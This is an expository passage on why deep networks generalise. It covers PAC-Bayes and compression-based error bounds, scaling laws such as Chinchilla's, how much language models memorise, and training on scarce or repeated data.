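Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used PAC-Bayes bounds to calculate the first informative guarantees for networks with more weights than training examples. Langford and Caruana had tried the idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the means and variances to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights.

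For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the divergence was 5,144 and the randomised network got 2.8% of the training images wrong. With δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√*m*/δ) is about 9, so the penalty is √(5,153/110,000), or 21.6%, and the error is guaranteed to be at most 24.4%. Dziugaite and Roy reported 16.1%, using a sharper version of the bound that, like the realisable counting bound, becomes tighter when the training error is near zero. The network has 471,000 weights, so a divergence of 5,144 is about 0.016 bits per weight.

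The error guarantees for the six networks trained on true labels ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. A network trained on random labels had a divergence of 201,131, and its guarantee was vacuous. The randomised networks misclassified about 3.4% of new images, and the original networks misclassified less than 2%.

### From a compressed file to a guarantee

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) connects the bound to file compression. The method removes most of the weights, rounds the rest to a few shared values, and encodes the positions and values of what remains. The divergence is at most the file's length in bits times ln 2, plus a small term for not knowing the length in advance. Adding noise to the remaining weights recovers some of the bits used to encode digits that don't matter.

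LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, kept 1.5% of them. Its effective size was 6.23 KB, and its error on ten-digit MNIST was guaranteed to be at most 46%. For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues reduced a small MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 5.93 MB to an effective 350 KB. It misclassified 35% of its training images and about 40% of the validation images. The guaranteed limit was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for guessing. The effective size is about 2.2 bits per training image, which gives a limit above 100% in the square-root form above, so the ImageNet result depends on a sharper inequality. Zhou and colleagues estimated that 30 KB would be small enough for a tight guarantee on a network with 10% training error and 30% test error. For that network, the sharper inequality gives a limit of about 32%.

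Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained networks to be compressible. They fixed a random matrix in advance and trained only a short list of numbers, which the matrix turns into changes to all the weights. The compressed network needs to store only that list, with each number rounded to one of a few levels. A thousand numbers at three bits each take 3,000 bits, roughly the size of their best MNIST network (0.38 KB). A longer list fits the data better but takes more bits to store, so they chose the length that gave the lowest error guarantee.

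For ImageNet, this choice favoured a very small network. Given its size of 46.3 KB and its error guarantee of about 94%, the network must have misclassified nearly three quarters of its training images. Much of the improvement on Zhou and colleagues' guarantee therefore came from accepting a less accurate network in exchange for a shorter description.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, which raises two problems for the bound. Tokens in a text depend on one another, and the usual loss, log-loss (here in bits), has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each whole document as one example and mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into every prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on any token is then at most about 18.9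 bits.

They pretrained models, the largest with more than 800 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of over nine billion tokens, again using a compressed form of training. Their best guarantees for fixed-length sequences were a next-token error of at most 96.17%, against 99.99% for guessing, and a loss of at most 12.09 bits, against 15.62. A loss of 12.09 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 4,400 on (geometric) average, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. The sequence guarantee also covers only new draws from a fixed collection of text, not new text from the web.

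In these experiments, larger models could be compressed further and had better guarantees. This overcame a limitation of the 2022 method, which gave better guarantees to networks with fewer weights.

| Work | Model | Training data | Guaranteed error | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 0.3–2.4 million weights, randomised | 55,000 digits, two classes | 16.1–22.3% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5, 6.23 KB | 60,000 digits | 46% | 90% |
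| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | LeNet-5, 0.38 KB | 60,000 digits | 11.6% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Convolutional network | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.2% | 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, 350 KB | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MobileViT, 46.3 KB | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | about 94% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Language models, up to 800 million weights or more | 9 billion tokens | 96.17% | 99.99% |

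Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that these language-model bounds required such heavy compression that the models wrote poor text. They count tokens instead of documents. If documents average a thousand tokens, this divides the square-root penalty by about 32 for the same compressed file, so the models need far less compression. Their guarantees are non-vacuous for models used in practice, including some as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. The proof compares each token's loss with the loss expected given everything before it. The guarantee therefore covers how well the model would predict a fresh next token after the contexts in its training text, which is weaker than a guarantee for new documents.

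### Paying only for the last step

A prior may contain anything learned from other data. In the 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues started the CIFAR-10 training from a network already trained on ImageNet, which improved the error guarantee from 58.2% to 35.1%. Two recent lines of work start from a language model, so the complexity penalty in their bounds covers only the changes made to that model.

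Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, keep the model fixed and search for the best instruction to give it. The hypothesis is the text of the prompt, and the prior is the probability that a language model gives to that text, an idea from Akinwande and others. They tested this on recognising hate speech, with 150–300 labelled examples. When the prior is conditioned on a description of the task, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a negative log probability of 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits. Its guaranteed error was 46.8% and its test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt, chosen only for accuracy, had a negative log probability of 83.3 nats and a vacuous guarantee. Madras and colleagues concede that 46.8% may be too high to be useful, and the differences in test error between prompts were small enough to be due to chance.

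Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a common way of improving a model's reasoning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. The model's outputs are random, so the researchers treat the random numbers behind each answer as part of the example, which makes the answer a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. They first train a strong "teacher" version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, without limiting its complexity. A "student" copy then learns to imitate the teacher by adjusting only a tiny set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels.

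The training sets held between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 percentage points below their measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the original model's accuracy. For a training set of about 450,000 problems, the reported penalty of 7–8 points corresponds to an update of roughly a kilobyte. This guarantee is the most informative of the recent ones because it shows that training taught the model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. It doesn't explain why the original model performed well, and it applies to the student, not the teacher.

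Both guarantees also assume that the starting model was not trained on the examples. This is hard to check when the examples come from public datasets that may have been in its pretraining data.

### Guarantees for the network people use

In most of these results, the guarantee applies to a substitute for the original network, which may be a randomised or compressed version of it or a network that imitates it. Bazinet and colleagues found a way to extend the guarantee to the original. If the original is wrong about an image, either the substitute is also wrong or the two disagree. The original's error is therefore at most the substitute's error plus the rate of disagreement, which one can estimate from unlabelled images that neither network trained on.

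For an unmodified ResNet18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, an older norm-based bound gave a limit of about 4 × 10^21 percent. The new method gave 35.1% with a compressed substitute, 28.1% with a randomised one, and 17.4% with an ordinary network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. The compressed substitute was pretrained on half the training images and changed so little afterwards that its description took 0.03 KB. The best results therefore come close to ordinary held-out testing. The method is also useful for comparing models, and guaranteed that some language models rounded to four bits per weight would disagree with the originals on only about 2% of new inputs.

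Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, base their bound on the model's internal activity instead of its weights. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound depends on the number of ways to choose which features the model may use. With 70,000 test sequences, it limits the loss to 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B. They call both bounds non-vacuous because they are below the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 15.62 and 17.97 bits respectively. A model can beat uniform guessing just by learning that some tokens are more common than others. The measured losses were around 7 bits.

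The bound's "sparse" set contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the GPT-2 dictionary, so it excludes only 177. The bound is also looser than it needs to be, because it uses an approximate formula for the number of possible sets. Counting the ways to leave out 177 features reduces the complexity penalty from 7 bits to about 1.4, and the whole bound to about 9.3. That would be a better guarantee, but it would weaken the case that sparsity explains the model's performance.

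### Comparison with a held-out test

Anyone who only wants to know a network's error is nearly always better off testing it on fresh labelled examples than calculating a generalisation bound. For Dziugaite and Roy's networks, held-out images gave an upper bound on the error of around 3%, while PAC-Bayes gave 16–22%. If Bazinet and colleagues' roughly 9,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images had labels, testing the ResNet18 on them would guarantee an error of at most about 6.5%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to their frozen model would give a tighter bound than theirs.

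Researchers can narrow the difference by using part of the training data to choose the prior. In the 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues lowered their error bound this way from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet. But they warn that the improvement explains little, because the more the learner does while choosing the prior, the less the posterior has to change. If the posterior doesn't change, the bound is just a held-out test of the prior. They showed that such a test alone matched or beat several published bounds of this kind.

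Zhou and colleagues defend loose bounds on different grounds. In their view, a bound is meant to give evidence that some property of the network, here having a short description, matters for generalisation. A held-out test would give the same number whatever the reason for the network's success. A test also uses up labelled examples, which matters with 200 of them but hardly at all with a million.

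### Whether a true bound explains anything

A valid bound shows that a compressible network must generalise to some extent. To explain generalisation, the bound should also get worse when generalisation does, and the compression bounds pass several tests of this. In the 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with 500,000 weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better guarantee. After they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions rely on, the convolutional network compressed less well than the fully connected one and had a worse guarantee. With shuffled labels, every upper bound on the error was 100%, which guarantees nothing.

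Zhou and colleagues proved a partial converse. A learner that does much better on its training examples than on new ones must store information about those examples, so its output can't have a short description on average. They also removed weights from networks that had fitted data with some random labels. None lost much accuracy when half their weights were removed, but beyond that, the networks trained on a larger share of random labels lost accuracy faster.

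These results don't fully explain why trained networks generalise. Lotfi and colleagues don't claim that a network has to be compressible to generalise, so a good network may generalise for reasons the code doesn't capture. Their bound also doesn't explain why a trained network has a short description. Dziugaite and Roy suggested that stochastic gradient descent finds solutions surrounded by many others that are nearly as good, but they didn't explain why it would. On CIFAR-10, the error bound of 58.2% guarantees an accuracy of only 41.8%, less than half of what a good network achieves.

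### Wilson's case that nothing is mysterious

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the 2022 and 2023 bounds, draws a stronger conclusion in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that a learner does best with a very flexible hypothesis class and a soft preference for simple solutions. In his account, this combination explains the ability to fit noisy labels exactly, the second fall in test error and the success of overparameterised models, and none of these is unique to neural networks. Wilson's penalised polynomials and the kernel machines that Zhang and colleagues tested show similar behaviour.

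PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds are decades old and allow for such a learner. In the papaya example, admitting every Boolean function added only one bit to the description of a short rule. Wilson does think deep learning is unusual in other ways, such as learning its own features and the range of problems on which one kind of network works well.

This is a good answer to the claim that large networks contradict learning theory. They contradict only the assumption that the size of the hypothesis class determines how much data a learner needs. LawrenceC criticised bounds based on that assumption, so the two positions overlap more than the titles suggest.

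Researchers still disagree about how much a soft preference for simplicity explains. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that simplicity depends on the code used to describe a network. The code in these bounds doesn't count the bits needed to specify the architecture, which researchers developed partly by testing on the same image collections. Counting those bits would change the bounds little, because picking one of a million architectures takes only 20 bits. The objection matters more for the explanation, since most of the useful preference may come from the architecture.

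Wilson's account also doesn't depend on stochastic gradient descent having a special role. In the 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues obtained almost the same guarantees when every step used the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee was 75.3%, compared with 74.7% for stochastic gradient descent, and on MNIST it was 11.2%, compared with 11.55%. But a guarantee of 75% is too loose to show the differences of a few percentage points that Peleg and Hein measured between training procedures.

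For a network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a guaranteed error of 10% requires a divergence of about 5,250, equivalent to a 950-byte file. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights and a true error of around 6%. Nobody has found a description of such a network that is close to 950 bytes. If one exists, a preference for simplicity could explain most of the network's performance. If none exists under any reasonable code, short descriptions are only part of the reason such networks predict well.

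## Parameters and training data in language models

The image networks of the 2010s had more weights than training examples and could memorise every label. The small Inception network that memorised random labels had 33 weights for each training photograph. Developers of language models usually train the model once over text that contains more tokens than the model has parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 for each parameter.

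The model is far too small to fit that text exactly, which would mean predicting every next token with certainty. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the model's file at about 32 GB. Even compressed to 3 bits per token, the text would take up more than 5 TB.

When a language model trains only once over its text, its loss on each new batch, measured before the weights adjust to that batch, is a fair test on unseen text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore use the training loss to estimate the test loss. Unless the text contains many duplicates, the generalisation gap is close to zero however many parameters the model has, so the remaining question is how low the loss can get.

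### Predicting loss from size and data

Loss here is the average log-loss per token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.5%, which is equivalent to 2.9 bits per token. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts this loss from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*.

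Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data were plentiful, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They also estimated how much data a model needs for its loss to come within about 2% of what it would reach with unlimited data:

*D* ≥ 5,000 × *N*^0.74.

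This gives 138 tokens per parameter for a model with a million parameters and 23 for one with a billion. Extrapolating to 100 billion parameters gives 7. Among scaling laws, this is the closest thing to a sample complexity, and the number of tokens required grows more slowly than the number of parameters. However, Kaplan and colleagues did not tune regularisation for each model size, and later experiments show that such tuning matters a great deal when data are scarce.

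Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by too little training. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They refitted the formula to 240 runs read off a published chart and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these constants to four cases.

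| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| An 8-billion model, short run | 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

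Gopher and Chinchilla are both from DeepMind and took about the same amount of computing to train. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their prediction that Gopher was too large for its budget. Chinchilla got 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Gopher got 60.0%. (The Llama figures are only indicative, since that model used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens.)

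### What "20 tokens per parameter" means

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it by the same amount as 1% more tokens. Chinchilla, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, is almost exactly at this point. Its loss would fall by 0.00028 with 1% more parameters and by 0.00027 with 1% more tokens.

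For ten times the computing, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for every run, regardless of length, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have.

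The ratio of 20 has held up fairly well since. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published implied about 70, but Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to the fitting error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio was about 20 under each reading. The ratio does depend on the tokenizer, however. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to the bytes of text, not the tokens. If each token covered twice as many bytes, the best ratio would be about 10.

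A language model doesn't need 20 tokens per parameter to generalise. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in a single pass over 40 billion tokens, or 5 per parameter, has no generalisation gap, meaning that it predicts new text as well as its training text. But it doesn't predict either very well, with a predicted loss of 2.27.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of running the trained model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth more computing to train than Chinchilla and has a slightly higher predicted loss, but it has about a ninth as many parameters. Morris and colleagues put all contemporary language models at 100 or more tokens per parameter. That is too high for the largest ones, since the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained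 on roughly the same amount of text as the 8B version and has closer to 40 tokens per parameter.

### How much a model can memorise

Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a model can store about its training data. They count a passage as memorised to the extent that having the model lets someone compress the passage into fewer bits.

"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) measured memorisation by how many bits a trained model saves when encoding its training data. A model could save bits on real text just by having learned English, so the paper first used random data, which has no general patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters were trained on sets of different sizes, and the bits saved were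 added up over each set. Every model with enough capacity memorised the small sets completely. On larger sets, the total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A model with one billion parameters could therefore hold about 3.6 billion bits (450 MB), enough for 5.1 million of the random sequences. If 3 bits of each token of real text were unpredictable even to a good model, that capacity would cover about 1.2 billion tokens, or roughly one per parameter. Training text with 20 tokens per parameter would then contain about 17 times as much unpredictable information as the model could store. For Llama 3 8B, the factor would be over 1,500. By contrast, if the small Inception network's weights could store as much per parameter as a transformer's, they could hold 36 times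 the 166,000 bits in its 50,000 random labels.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same design with another family of small transformers and got a lower estimate of 0.78 bits per parameter, which would be 98 MB for a billion parameters. Both figures measure how much the models stored under a particular training method, so their true capacity may be higher.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. Models memorised their training passages while the training set was small. Test loss was highest when the information in the set was about equal to the model's capacity, and fell quickly once there was more, which is a double descent in the amount of data. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to save room by using what passages have in common, and that this leads to generalisation.

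This is plausible for their experiments, but it can't be a general requirement, since image networks predict well even when they could memorise their training data many times over.

### Why single examples can be worth memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some memorisation is necessary for accurate prediction, whereas on the capacity account good models memorise less.

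Suppose a training set of 50,000 papayas contains one purple papaya, which was tasty, and the other papayas don't help to predict whether purple ones are tasty. If one in 50,000 among all papayas is purple, memorising this example improves the learner's predictions for a group large enough to matter. If only one in ten million is purple, memorising it gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise in both to benefit in the first.

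Whether this matters depends on how many such groups there are. In a *long-tailed* distribution, many groups are individually rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their groups. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

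Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner is likely to predict it correctly when the example is in the training set but unlikely to when it is left out. Averaged over the training set, the difference between these two probabilities equals the expected generalisation gap. A low true error can therefore require a large gap, and a learner that keeps its gap small may predict worse. The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples, because the learner cannot detect a wrong label on a lone example.

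One piece of evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. On house-number photographs, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for ordinary training. These methods also add random noise, so forgetting rare cases may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical data sets. Text does have a long tail of rare cases, though, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

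### Larger models learn rarer tasks

The fitted scaling law predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would still have a loss of 1.99, slightly above the 1.97 that Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion tokens. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) start from this kind of comparison in *Why Larger Models Learn More* and ask what the larger model learns that the smaller one never does.

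One theory uses a simplified model with a limited number of units, each able to hold one feature. A feature's value is its strength multiplied by how often its task occurs, and the best model of a given size keeps the most valuable features. For example, one task might make up 99% of the data and another 1%, and each might have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's best feature is worth 0.01, while the common task's ninth feature is worth 0.0122 and its tenth 0.0099. A model with nine units therefore uses all of them for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however much data it is trained on, but a model with ten units uses the tenth for the rare task.

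In one experiment, language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 210 billion tokens, with two invented tasks mixed in. One task was comparing symbols that have a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. The frequency of the task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also got new examples right, so they had not just memorised the training examples.

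Huang and colleagues attribute this to how much a model retains between rare examples. In a small model, updates from ordinary text undo what a rare example taught, while in a large one, enough survives for the next example to add to it. When they gave models the same number of examples in bunches with longer gaps between them, the models learned the task less well. They also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction the invented task needed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The value was about 0.10 for a 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and almost exactly zero for a 1-billion-parameter model.

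A larger model can need fewer examples to learn a rare task, which is the opposite of what counting hypotheses suggests. The experiments didn't cover the largest models, and Huang and colleagues note that adding more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

### Training repeatedly on the same text

Scarce data bring back the classical problem of overfitting. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), each year the amount of web text grows by about 3% while the computing developers use for training grows fourfold. Developers may therefore have to train on the same text many times, as researchers did with image collections.

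Kim and colleagues fixed the training set at 200 million tokens and put no limit on computing. They first used the customary weight decay of 0.1. A model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes, and one with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million, even when they chose the best number of passes for each. They then tuned the weight decay for each size as well. The largest models needed a value of 3.2, about 30 times the usual one, and with this change the loss fell steadily as models grew. With *N* in billions of parameters, it followed

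*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02.

The largest model had seven parameters per token, 140 times Chinchilla's ratio. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could have stored the unpredictable part of its training text about five times over, yet it predicted new text better than the smaller models did. So a language model can generalise even when its capacity exceeds the information in its training data, if training discourages memorising strongly enough. Similarly, in linear regression, the best ridge penalty removes the peak in test error.

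Averaging the predictions of several models helped more than enlarging one. The formula gives a limit of 3.43 for a single model, but three averaged models with 300 million parameters each already did better. With many models, each trained to overfit somewhat more, the estimated limit was 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the limit reached by averaging larger models.

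Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the scaling law. In their simplest version, the extra loss is

*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *R* is the number of passes after the first, *U* is the number of different tokens, and *P* is a constant that depends on the training method. Doubling the model doubles the penalty, and so does halving the text. Repeated tokens still count as training, so another pass helps until the penalty outweighs the benefit. Hundreds of runs with up to 16 passes fitted this better than an older formula in which repetition loses its value but never does harm.

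Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut *P* by about 70%. It also made models worse when they were trained on the text only once, so strong regularisation helps only when text is scarce relative to computing power. In one test with 250 million tokens and a large computing budget, the best model under the usual weight decay had 3 billion parameters and reached a loss of 3.14 after two passes. Under strong weight decay, the best model had 1 billion parameters and reached a loss of 3.01 after six passes.

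Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, show another way the Chinchilla formula fails here. Because it adds separate terms for model size and data, it implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. In their runs, with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens, extra text helped the larger models more, because a small model can't use all the information in the text it already has.

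They also tried hiding random tokens in the input during part of the training, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a passage by its incidental details. Adding this to strong weight decay lowered the loss at every model size, from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest model on 100 million tokens. They estimate that it helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

The fitted formula also predicts the loss of an infinitely large, well-regularised model, which is 3.31 with 100 million tokens and 2.83 with 400 million. In this range, the amount of text limits the loss, and adding parameters does no harm. All these experiments are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the same weight decay settings work for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

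### Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing language model on a small set of examples of a desired behaviour, and it combines the most parameters with the least data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, or 65 million parameters per example. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then a leading model, for 43% of test prompts.

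The model could have stored those 1,000 examples about 100,000 times over, so limited capacity doesn't explain the result. The loss on held-out answers rose as fine-tuning went on, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but the quality of the answers improved.

This is possible because the model has already been trained on trillions of tokens or, in LIMA's case, more than a trillion. It can already write good answers, and the examples mainly teach it which kind of text to produce. As in the guarantees for prompts and reasoning models, the relevant complexity is that of the change to the pretrained model.

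In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how many numbers must be trained to fine-tune a language model. They trained a short list of numbers in place of all the weights, the method that Lotfi and colleagues later used to compress image networks. One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, with about 3,700 training pairs. On this task RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed about 200 numbers to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Larger pretrained models generally needed fewer numbers than smaller ones.

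Describing 200 numbers at five bits each takes 1,000 bits. With 3,700 examples, the description-length bound on the true error is then the training error plus about 31 percentage points. That is a weak guarantee, but describing 355 million weights at 16 bits each would add more than 70,000 points instead of 31. Zhu and colleagues got tighter guarantees for reasoning models because they had far more examples.

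Teaching a model new material takes much more text than changing how it answers. Kim and colleagues continued a model's training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Several passes over this text, combined with averaging, gave better results than the standard method did with 73 billion tokens.
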